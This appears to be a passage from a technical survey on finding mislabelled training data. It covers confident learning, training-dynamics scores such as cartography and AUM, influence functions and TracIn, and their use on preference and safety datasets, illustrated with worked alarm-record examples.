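Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to the training set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common apparent error was in 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method confidently assigned to "missile". Another 433 images showed the reverse. A missile is a kind of projectile, so both labels are true of such a picture, although the paper's abstract describes the 645 as mislabelled. The fault is in the class list, which treats the two classes as mutually exclusive. Correcting the images one by one would still leave future labellers to choose between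 two true labels.

Several of the next largest counts had similar causes. Confident learning counted 539 images labelled "tub" as "bathtub", and 417 images labelled as one of two classes named "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, as the other. "Corn" and "ear" also overlap, since an ear can be an ear of corn. A large count for one pair of classes is therefore a good reason to read the class definitions before relabelling anything.

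The MIT lecture *Label Errors and Confident Learning* separates "ontological issues", such as having both "tub" and "bathtub" as classes, from ordinary label errors and from images that show several objects. For such pairs, it recommends keeping only one class. That would suit the photographs, but merging classes can be dangerous in safety work. If a plant used both "gas leak" and "toxic gas leak", merging them could hide which alarms require an evacuation. Allowing both labels on one record would keep the distinction.

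People checked a random sample of 500 flagged ImageNet images and judged that 58% had some problem. That figure includes faulty class definitions and images with several objects, so the share of plain labelling mistakes was lower.

The flags also depend on what the model can represent. In a test on Amazon reviews, Northcutt and colleagues used a simple classifier that averaged the representations of short word sequences. Most of its flags looked reasonable, but it handled sarcasm badly. For example, it ranked the one-star label on the review "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" among the most likely errors.

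### The audit of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning as a filter for a much larger check of ten widely used datasets: six of images, three of text and one of sound. They examined each dataset's test set, or the whole dataset if it had no separate test set. For each one, they estimated the number of wrong labels and flagged that many records, starting with those where the model's predicted probability for the recorded label fell furthest below that of the most likely alternative.

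Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then independently judged each flagged record. They saw clear examples of the recorded class and of the class the model suggested, and chose one, both or neither. A flag counted as confirmed if fewer than three of the five accepted the recorded label. For the two largest collections, the workers judged only a random sample of the flags.

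On average, the workers upheld 51% of the flags, and by the audit's estimate at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The share of flags upheld varied widely between datasets. Workers upheld 275 of 307 flags in a collection of sound clips but only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10.

An upheld flag did not always mean that another label was correct. Of 5,440 flagged ImageNet images, workers upheld 2,916:

| Workers' judgement of the upheld ImageNet flags | Images |
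|---|---|
| A majority preferred the model's label | 1,428 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |
| A majority said that both labels applied | 597 |
| A majority said that neither label applied | 293 |

Only about a quarter of all flagged images had a clear replacement label, so a program that switched every flagged label to the model's suggestion would have introduced many new errors.

To see what the filter had missed, experts reviewed a flagged and an unflagged image from nearly every ImageNet class. They spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' 5, and found problems with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Flagging was therefore useful for deciding what to review first, but nine in ten images had no flag, so most of the problems were among those. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that about 20% of ImageNet's labels had a problem, compared with the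 6% they had found through flags. In more than half of the faulty unflagged images, both labels applied. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, also found that confident learning underestimated the error rate, by a factor of two to six.

The audit describes two ways the method can fail. It can miss a wrong label when the model gives the true class too low a probability for the record to reach that class's threshold. It can also flag a correct label when the model gives another class too high a probability. The false flags included unusual examples of their class, such as a picture of part of an antique sewing machine, a view of a runway from a cockpit, and a badly drawn 5.

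People can also confirm a wrong correction. Workers agreed to change one ImageNet label from "tick" to "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider, which is neither.

A more accurate model is not necessarily better at finding errors. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 image models on the 1,428 pictures for which workers had preferred a new label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first at predicting the original wrong labels but 29th at predicting the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, ranked last on the original labels and first on the corrected ones. This may be because larger models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes, which would make those mistakes harder to detect. The test may also have favoured ResNet-18, because the audit had selected pictures whose labels disagreed with the predictions of ResNet-50, a network of the same family.

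### Adding estimates of uncertainty

Later work tried to stop confident learning from acting on uncertain predictions. In *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024) used Monte Carlo dropout, which predicts each record several times while randomly switching off parts of the network. They averaged five predictions for each record and calculated the entropy of the average, which is the sum of −p log p over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly across classes.

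Their main change was to the count matrix, which now counts a record towards a class only if the record reaches the usual threshold and its entropy is no higher than the average for records with that label. The alarm block has an entropy of 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. Suppose the model became less sure about other safe alarms and the threshold for "safe" fell to 0.6. The original matrix would count the whole block as safe and flag the 40 danger labels. The entropy condition would prevent this as long as the average entropy for "safe" stayed below 0.67. But the method still prunes by noise rate afterwards, so it could remove danger labels from the block as described above.

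Jakubik and colleagues also combine several detectors by voting. One version counts each of the five dropout predictions as a vote, while another uses different algorithms and flags a label only if enough of them agree. In tests on images with artificially swapped labels, the entropy condition generally produced fewer false alarms but missed somewhat more errors.

Even so, removing the flagged images did not always help. One test used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training images in 200 classes, with 5% of the labels swapped. Pruning by noise rate flagged 31,669 images and the entropy version flagged 23,174, both several times the number of swapped labels. With either version, training without the flagged images gave a less accurate model than training on all 100,000 images.

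*Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about an input, which entropy measures, from a mismatch between prediction and label, which low self-confidence indicates. Every record in the alarm block has the same entropy, but self-confidence is 0.6 for the safe labels and 0.4 for the dangerous ones. A label is more suspect when both entropy and self-confidence are low, because the model clearly favours another class. When entropy is high, it may be better to review the input and all its labels than to remove the minority labels.

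## What does the course of training reveal about a label?

Confident learning evaluates a label using predictions from a model that never trained on the record. Evidence from the training run takes less computation to collect. A neural network usually goes through the whole training set many times, and each pass is called an epoch. If a program saves the prediction for every record at each epoch, a team can see how quickly the network fitted each label. These prediction histories tend to differ between wrong and correct labels.

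### Why networks fit wrong labels late

Training adjusts the network in small steps, and each record pushes the prediction towards its own label. The push is proportional to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. Suppose 100 similar alarms are all harmless, but 10 of them are labelled "dangerous". At first the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every record pushes with a strength of 0.5. The 90 correct labels push towards "safe" with a total strength of 45, and the 10 wrong ones push back with 5. Once the network gives "safe" a probability of 0.95, each correct label pushes with only 0.05, for a total of 4.5, while the wrong labels push back with a total of 9.5.

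If the 100 alarms were identical, the network would settle at a probability of 0.9 for the correct label. Real alarms differ, and a large network can use the differences to fit the 10 wrong labels one by one, which is called memorisation. By the end of training, the network may give even a wrong label a high probability, so predictions from earlier in training are the useful ones.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, then memorised the wrong labels. They also proved that this sequence occurs even in a simple linear classifier, provided the data have enough dimensions. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*,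 Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with random wrong labels. As a network memorised more of these labels, its predictions for the training digits carried more information about them. Its predictions for new digits carried almost no information about wrong labels drawn in the same way, so the network had learned individual mistakes rather than a general rule.

However, networks do not always learn correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) used the whole training set for every step instead of the usual small random batches. Their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the start, both on arithmetic problems and on handwritten digits. They suggest that in this kind of training, a record with a wrong label can influence each training step more than a record with a correct one.

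Systematic mistakes also weaken the pattern. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, point out that if annotators regularly label trucks as automobiles, the wrong labels are consistent and the network learns them quickly. A team can check its set-up by adding some known errors and seeing when the network fits them.

### Data cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, summarise each example's history in three numbers. If p_t is the probability of the recorded label at the end of epoch t, and there are E epochs, then:

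- confidence is the mean of p_1 to p_E
- variability is their standard deviation, √(sum of (p_t − confidence)² ÷ E)
- correctness is the share of epochs in which the model predicted the recorded label

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map with three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous examples have high variability. Researchers choose where to draw the boundaries. In *Data filtering methods for training language models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) classify every example with above-median variability as ambiguous, which puts about half of any dataset in that region.

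Swayamdipta and colleagues tested what each region contributes by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on selected thirds of WinoGrande. WinoGrande contains about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank and two possible answers. They then measured accuracy on WinoGrande and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a similar test from a different source.

| Training examples | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
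|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the data gave better results on the outside test than training on the full set. But with only the most ambiguous 17%, the model did no better than chance until the researchers replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones. Training on the hardest third also worked well, so deleting every low-confidence example would discard useful data along with the mistakes.

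To test whether low confidence reveals labelling errors, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence. A linear classifier using only the confidence score then separated flipped from unflipped examples with an F1 score of 100% on a balanced test set. One using only variability scored 70%.

This was an easy test, because the flipped labels all came from the easy-to-learn region, where a wrong label stands out most. On the original labels, the detector flagged only 31 of the 40,000 examples. Two members of the team then relabelled samples without seeing the recorded labels. They judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones, so confidence was a good guide to which examples to check first. It was a very poor guide to how many had problems,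 because 13% of the unflagged examples would be about 5,000, while 67% of 31 is only 21. The 13% comes from a sample of about 50, but even a true rate of 5% would leave about 2,000 problems unflagged.

### Area under the margin

Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hide differences in the raw scores behind them. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, therefore work with the raw scores, or logits. At each epoch they subtract the highest score among the other classes from the score of the recorded label. The area under the margin is the average of these differences over the epochs:

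AUM = average over epochs of (score of the recorded label − highest score of any other class)

A low value is suspicious. The logit margin used in the rest of this section is the same difference with the opposite sign, so a high margin is suspicious.

A cutoff of zero can flag many correct labels. With 40% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues instead set the cutoff using deliberate errors. For N examples in c classes, they move N/(c + 1) randomly chosen examples into an invented class. These threshold samples are certainly mislabelled, so the network can fit them only by memorising. They stop training before the first drop in the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and flag any remaining example whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the threshold samples.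 A second run with different threshold samples checks the examples that served as threshold samples in the first.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, removing the flagged images cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. Training on only the correct labels gave 9.7%. On CIFAR-100 with its ordinary labels, the method removed 13% of the images and reduced the error from 33.0% to 31.8%.

The cutoff based on an invented class worked poorly when 40% of each CIFAR-10 class received the same wrong label. Removing the flagged images reduced the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. If 40% of bird pictures are labeled "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a probability of about 0.4 for every bird. It gives the invented class a probability of only about 1/11, so the wrong "dog" labels look more plausible than the planted ones and are not flagged.

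Later work applies these scores beyond images. *DynClean* (2025) uses threshold samples to clean labels that mark names in text. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) averages the scores over successive decision trees instead of epochs, an approach that would suit a table of alarm measurements.

Pickler and colleagues combine the two approaches in a score that ranked consistently near the top of their benchmark. They average each class's probability over the epochs before computing the margin:

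average-probability logit margin = ln(highest average probability of any other class ÷ average probability of the recorded label)

Averaging the probabilities before computing the margin limits the effect of a single extreme prediction. Suppose there are two classes and the recorded label has a probability of 0.6 in three epochs but 0.0001 in a fourth. The AUM is about −2.0, which makes the label look very suspicious. The average probability is 0.45, so the average-probability margin is only 0.2.

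### Four epochs of training

The table shows these scores for five invented alarm records, each with two possible labels. With two labels, the recorded label's raw score minus the other label's equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the softmax probability of the recorded label.

| Record | p at epochs 1 to 4 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | AUM | Average-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
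| Ordinary alarm, correctly labelled safe | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 4/4 | 2.37 | −1.99 |
| Harmless alarm, wrongly labelled dangerous | 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0/4 | −1.52 | 1.39 |
| Rare danger, correctly labelled dangerous | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0/4 | −1.55 | 1.39 |
| Alarm block, labelled dangerous | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0/4 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
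| Alarm block, labelled safe | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 4/4 | 0.41 | −0.41 |

The wrong label has a confidence of (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30)/4 = 0.20 and an average-probability margin of ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. The correct label on the rare danger has the same confidence and margin, and a slightly worse AUM.

### Identical inputs with opposite labels

The two rows for the alarm block mirror each other, and this would happen in any training run. At the end of an epoch, the model gives identical inputs identical probabilities. If the probability of "dangerous" is p_t, a record labelled dangerous gets p_t and a record labelled safe gets 1 − p_t. Write m for the average of p_t over the epochs. The confidences are then m and 1 − m, which add up to 1. At each epoch, the second record differs from its average by

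(1 − p_t) − (1 − m) = −(p_t − m)

This is the first record's difference with the sign reversed. Squaring removes the sign, so both records have the same variability. Their correctness scores add up to 1 unless an epoch has an exact tie, and both margin scores change sign.

Training pulls m towards the share of dangerous labels in the block, which is 0.4. The map therefore shows which label is in the minority, but not which label is wrong. The low-confidence labels are wrong if all the alarms were harmless, the high-confidence labels are wrong if all were dangerous, and every label may be correct if a feature is missing. The training history would be the same in each case. More epochs would not help, because the network has no distinguishing details it could use to memorise the minority labels.

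The regions of the map don't answer the question either. Under Shevchenko and Bruches's median rule, both labels in the block would count as hard to learn if most other alarms had higher confidence and higher variability, and as ambiguous if most had lower variability.

Threshold samples would make the minority labels look wrong. With two classes, Pleiss and colleagues' method moves a third of all records into the invented class as threshold samples. On average, the block would then have 40 safe labels, 27 dangerous ones and 33 invented ones. Once the model learned these proportions, the margin would be ln(27/40), or about −0.4, for the dangerous labels and ln(33/40), or about −0.2, for the threshold samples. About a tenth of all threshold samples would come from the block, and the rest would normally have lower margins, so the cutoff would be about −0.2. The method would then flag every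 dangerous label left in the block.

The mirroring is exact only when there are two classes, the inputs are identical and the predictions are saved at the same moment. With a third class, the two confidences can add up to less than 1 and the variabilities can differ. Pickler and colleagues save predictions while each epoch is still running, so the model changes slightly between two identical records in different batches, and they mirror each other only approximately. If the inputs are similar but not identical, the network may eventually use the small differences to memorise both labels, in which case the probability of each record's label rises late in training.

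Real disagreement between annotators produces a similar pattern during training. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs that several people labelled, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that low confidence often went with disagreement. An example's variability added little information about agreement beyond what its confidence already gave.

### Rare dangers among the hard examples

An example can be hard to learn because many similar examples contradict its label, or because few similar examples support it. Only the first reason suggests that the label is wrong. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes separating unusual examples from mislabelled ones as a neglected problem and warns that filters discard rare but valid cases.

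Shevchenko and Bruches illustrated this risk when they fine-tuned a Russian language model to judge whether sentences were acceptable and removed the examples with the lowest confidence. Of the 1,234 removed, 1,160 came from the rarer class, "unacceptable". The average F1 score over the two classes fell from 0.664 to 0.644. It fell further, to 0.630, when they removed the same number at random, so the filter had some ability to choose harmful examples.

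Rare cases are also more likely to actually be mislabeled. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) observes that annotators more often give rare examples a common label than the reverse. If a rare danger resembles routine alarms, the model may assign high confidence to a wrong "safe" label, and the label may pass every check.

Pan and colleagues try to keep correct but difficult labels by checking whether the model's predictions move toward them during training. At each epoch, they subtract each other class's probability from that of the recorded label, which gives one gap per class. They then apply the Mann-Kendall test to each gap, comparing all pairs of epochs and counting how often the later value is higher or lower. If every gap shows a significant upward trend, they keep the example, even if its average score is poor.

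In the four-epoch table, the rare danger has five rises, no falls and one tie, while the wrong label has two of each. Four epochs are too few for a significant result, but the trend separates the two records, which confidence could not do. Adding the trend test to AUM raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.3% to 63.8% when 40% of the labels had been changed to a similar class. With 20% random errors, the gain was only 0.1 percentage points.

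Like confident learning, the test assumes that each class receives its own label more often than any other. If reviewers usually record a rare danger as safe, the trend will point to the wrong label. In the alarm block, an upward trend for one label is always a downward trend for the other, so the test can rescue examples of only one label.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the signed entropy integral for the same purpose. The method computes the entropy of the prediction at each epoch, makes it negative if the top prediction differs from the recorded label, and adds up the values. A hard but correctly labelled example starts with negative values and later collects positive ones, while a mislabelled example's values usually stay negative. On chest X-rays with real labelling errors, the method had an F1 score of 83.6%, compared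 with 80.3% for AUM.

Contradictory labels are a problem for this score because their entropy stays high. The sum is −1.87 for the wrong label in the four-epoch table and −2.68 for a danger label in the alarm block, so the score ranks the block's danger labels as more suspect than the actual error. Li and colleagues exclude annotator disagreement and ambiguous labels from the scope of their method.

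### Fine-tuning language models

Language models also pass through stages when they train on wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites Tänzer and colleagues, who found that BERT, an early language model, goes through fitting, settling and memorisation. It also cites evidence that training only a small set of added parameters limits memorisation. This might keep wrong labels detectable for longer.

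In the paper's tests, the effect of flipped labels depended heavily on the model, so a score that works on one model may fail on another. Flipping 40% of the labels in a set of reviews lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2, a model with half a billion parameters, but only from 94.1% to 85.1% for the larger Llama-2.

Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, which leaves a short training history for each example. Shevchenko and Bruches normally trained for 3 epochs but needed 10 to get stable cartography scores. Training for too long, however, can make label errors harder to detect from loss. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) found that the losses of correct and wrong examples became more alike as BERT trained on data with 40% systematic errors. *MANTRA* (2025) drops suspect examples gradually during fine-tuning, so the model still sees varied data at the start.

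*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) applies the idea to models that learn by generating several answers to a problem and receiving a reward for each one that matches the recorded answer. Early in training, correct answers became more common even on problems with a wrong recorded answer, because the model had learned from other problems. The method replaces a recorded answer with the model's most common answer when that answer becomes steadily more frequent and stays consistent over time.

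That is reasonable for a mathematics problem with one correct answer. In the alarm block, the most common answer would be "safe", and its probability would rise from about 0.5 to 0.6 and stay there. Such a rule could therefore relabel all 40 danger records as safe, whatever caused the disagreement.

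## Can influence functions trace a wrong label?

Confidence and margin scores measure how well a model fits a label. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training record counted slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. A team can start from a prediction it knows to be wrong and look for the training records that pushed the model towards it. The team can also look for labels that the model would fit much worse if it had not trained on them, because a wrong label usually gets little support from other records.

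### From retraining to a formula

The direct way to measure a record's effect on a model is to delete the record, retrain and compare the two models. Doing this for each of 1,000 alarm records would take 1,000 extra training runs. Influence functions estimate the same effect from one trained model.

Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss over n records. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a single record z.

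1. Giving z a little extra weight, ε, adds εg to the total gradient, which is then no longer zero.
2. The parameters have to move by some amount Δ to bring it back to zero. Moving them changes the gradient by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss.
3. Solving HΔ + εg = 0 gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g.
4. Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it moves the parameters by about H⁻¹g/n.
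5. That move changes the loss on any other record z′ by about its own gradient, g′, times the move.

The result is

change in the loss on z′ when z is deleted ≈ (1/n) g′ᵀH⁻¹g

A positive value means that z helps the model predict the label of z′, and a negative value means that z makes this harder. If z′ is z itself, the formula gives the record's self-influence:

self-influence of z = (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹g

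This is roughly how much the loss on z would rise if the model had not trained on it. The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, that it has a single minimum with upward curvature in every direction, and that training has reached this minimum. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, but deep networks generally do not.

### The alarm block under logistic regression

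Logistic regression computes the probability of danger, p, from a weighted sum of the inputs x. The gradient for one record is (p − y)x, where y is 1 for a danger label and 0 for a safe one. In the alarm block, p is 0.4, so each danger label has a gradient of −0.6x and each safe label has a gradient of 0.4x. The gradients of the 40 danger labels add up to −24x and those of the 60 safe labels add up to 24x, so they cancel.

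Self-influence squares the gradient, so the danger and safe labels do not cancel. Every record in the block has the same x and H, so a danger label has 0.6²/0.4² = 2.25 times the self-influence of a safe one.

The estimates can be very accurate. If the block has its own parameter and no other parameter affects the block, the relevant entry of H is 100 × 0.4 × 0.6/n, or 24/n, and after retraining the predicted probability of danger equals the new share of danger labels in the block.

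| Record deleted | Estimated change in p | Change in p after retraining | Self-influence | Rise in its own loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One danger label | −0.0060 | −0.0061 | 0.0150 | 0.0153 |
| One safe label | +0.0040 | +0.0040 | 0.0067 | 0.0068 |

Even an almost exact estimate of influence cannot show which labels are wrong, because self-influence marks the minority label whether or not it is wrong. Within the block, self-influence gives the same ranking as low self-confidence because the records differ only in their labels.

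Self-influence also depends on how rare a kind of alarm is. If one kind occurs only five times, with four danger labels and one safe label, and has its own parameter, its danger labels have a self-confidence of 0.8, twice that of the danger labels in the block. Yet their self-influence is 0.2²/(5 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.05, more than three times as high, because so few other records affect the prediction. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes high self-influence as typical of both outliers and mislabelled examples. A correct label on a rare danger can therefore look suspicious by this measure too.

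A trusted label from outside the training set adds information that self-influence lacks. Suppose an expert inspects a new alarm with the same inputs as the block. If the expert finds it dangerous, all 60 safe labels count as harmful under the formula, because deleting any one of them would lower the loss on the new record by about 0.01. If the expert finds it safe, all 40 danger labels count as harmful instead. One inspection is not enough to identify wrong labels when identical inputs can have different true classes. If experts inspected 100 such alarms and found 40 dangerous, the trusted gradients would cancel, and every record in the block would have zero influence on the total loss over those 100 alarms.

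### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by following the training run itself. When training takes a step on record z with learning rate η, the parameters change by −ηg. The loss on z′ then falls by about η(g · g′), the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding this up over every step that used z gives the record's total effect. Since few teams save the parameters at every step, the practical version uses a handful of saved checkpoints:

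TracIn(z, z′) = sum over checkpoints of η(g · g′)

Self-influence is then the sum of η|g|². TracIn does not require training to have reached a minimum, but it relies on other approximations. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the idealised version unrealistic because it assumes each step uses one example and no momentum (a carry-over from earlier steps). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

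For logistic regression, |g| is (1 − self-confidence) times the length of x. If we assume a constant learning rate and inputs of equal length, we can leave out both constants and score the records in the previous section's four-epoch table. The correctly labelled rare danger scores 2.62, just above the wrongly labelled harmless alarm at 2.60. In the alarm block, the danger labels, which are the minority, score about 1.45, again more than twice as high as the safe labels at about 0.65.

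These training-record scores needed only the saved probabilities, so in this simple case they take much less computation than influence functions. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on how the inner layers represent the input.

Garima and colleagues argue that tracing is better suited to datasets with copies, because deleting one of several copies may change almost nothing even if the copies together have a large influence. In the alarm block, an extreme example, deleting one danger label lowers p from 0.4 to 0.394, but deleting all 40 and retraining lowers it to zero.

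### Tests with planted errors

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on the Enron1 email dataset, using 4,147 emails for training and 1,035 for testing. They flipped a random 10% of the training labels and trained a logistic regression on word counts. They simulated a reviewer who worked down a ranked list and corrected each flipped label. In 40 repetitions with different flips, ranking by self-influence repaired the dataset with fewer checks than ranking by training loss or checking at random. This was a favourable test, since the model met the formula's assumptions and the errors were random.

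Garima and colleagues made the errors more plausible by training a network on CIFAR-10, then changing 10% of the labels to the wrong class that the network had rated most likely. Training on the altered labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. When they ranked the images by TracIn self-influence, computed from only the network's last layer, the top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions and another attribution method each found less than half of the wrong labels in their top 20%.

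In a training set of 50,000 images, checking 10,000 would find at least 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, though most of the images checked would have correct labels. The comparison did not include simple scores such as training loss or AUM, so it does not show that using gradients was worth the extra computation. The errors found also depended on the checkpoint. An early checkpoint exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned different classes at different times.

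A training example can have high influence on a bad prediction even when its label is right. In another of Koh and Liang's experiments, a logistic regression predicted whether about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. Only 3 of the 24 young children in the data had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then made many mistakes on children in the test set. For one such mistake, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The researchers could find the cause this way, but the remedy was to restore the missing children, since nobody had altered the four labels.

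### Do the estimates hold for deep networks?

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of deleting records and training further. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a small network on the Iris flower data, the correlation was 0.97 when training penalised large parameters and 0.51 when it did not. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images tried.

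The retraining results were also unreliable on ImageNet. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. Further training can therefore hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates answer a different question from retraining. They give three main reasons for the mismatch:

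- A network has many good solutions, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a damping term, which has the effect of keeping the parameters near their current values.
- Training usually stops before the minimum, so continuing it changes the model even if no record is missing.

Bae and colleagues propose comparing influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response function instead of with retraining. This function describes how the model changes when it stops fitting one record while a penalty keeps its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were. They deleted random training examples from a set of handwritten digits and, for five kinds of network, compared the predicted changes in test loss with the results of both methods. The predictions' correlation with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45,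 and their correlation with the proximal Bregman response function ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. For logistic regression, the estimates nearly matched retraining.

Under this defence, a high influence score does not reliably predict how a deep network will behave after someone deletes the record and retrains the network, so a team that needs to know this still has to retrain.

A ranking based on inexact estimates can still be useful, because a reviewer only needs the wrong labels to be near the top. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the digits in a training set, then ranked all the digits in the set by self-influence, computed from the new target. The top 20% contained over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions gave similar results. However, they compared these rankings only with random checking, which would find about 20% of the wrong labels after checking the same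 number of digits.

Basu and colleagues' low correlations also matter less for tracing a wrong label than they seem to. Most of their digit tests compared the order of only the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image, and a reviewer who plans to check all 40 does not need them in the right order.

### Finding bad preference labels

Large language models have too many parameters for an exact Hessian, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses a damped approximation. Following Bae and colleagues, it treats the result as an estimate of the alternative target. *Steering by Influence* (2026) interprets its results the same way.

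In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied such an approximation to preference labels, each recording which of two answers a person judged better. They used 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset to train a reward model based on the language model Llama-3-8B. In one test, they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.2% to favour answers that flatter or agree with the user.

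They measured each label's effect on a trusted set, rather than its self-influence. For the length test, the trusted set was 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. They reported the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Influence scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, while simpler scores, including self-confidence, reached about 0.6. Influence also found more flipped labels than GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, at the same rate of false alarms, though newer models might do better.

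Min and colleagues then ranked the dataset's original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. The ranking was good for choosing which labels to review, but automatically flipping all 100 would have made 38 correct labels wrong.

Much of this success comes from the trusted set. If the preferred answers in that set are short, labels that favour long answers look harmful, but reviewers with a different standard might accept some of them. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect the bias, but using a trusted set from another dataset lowered the AUC to 0.62.

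The method is slow but feasible. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which let them process 100,000 comparisons in 11.1 hours. Computing the influence scores then took about 92 seconds. DataInf, an earlier method without compression, needed 28.8 hours. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used only one small dataset because of the computation required. It found that plain gradient similarity was better than influence functions at identifying helpful comparisons but possibly worse at identifying harmful ones.

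### Finding unsafe training examples

Influence can also help find training examples that teach a language model to give harmful answers. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) explains that unsafe examples should have an unusually large effect on unsafe outputs. It recommends gradient similarity for large models because full influence estimates require too much computation.

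*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by hiding between 66 and 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Each method ranked the training examples by their connection to a few known unsafe ones. A harder version also included about 100 safe refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. The results are for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, except for those of WildGuard, a ready-made guard model.

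| Method | What it compares or judges | Without added refusals | With added refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Whether each example is unsafe | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Representation similarity | The model's internal representations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Gradient similarity | Directions of the gradients | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| LESS | Gradients, in a version designed for language models | 0.695 | 0.481 |
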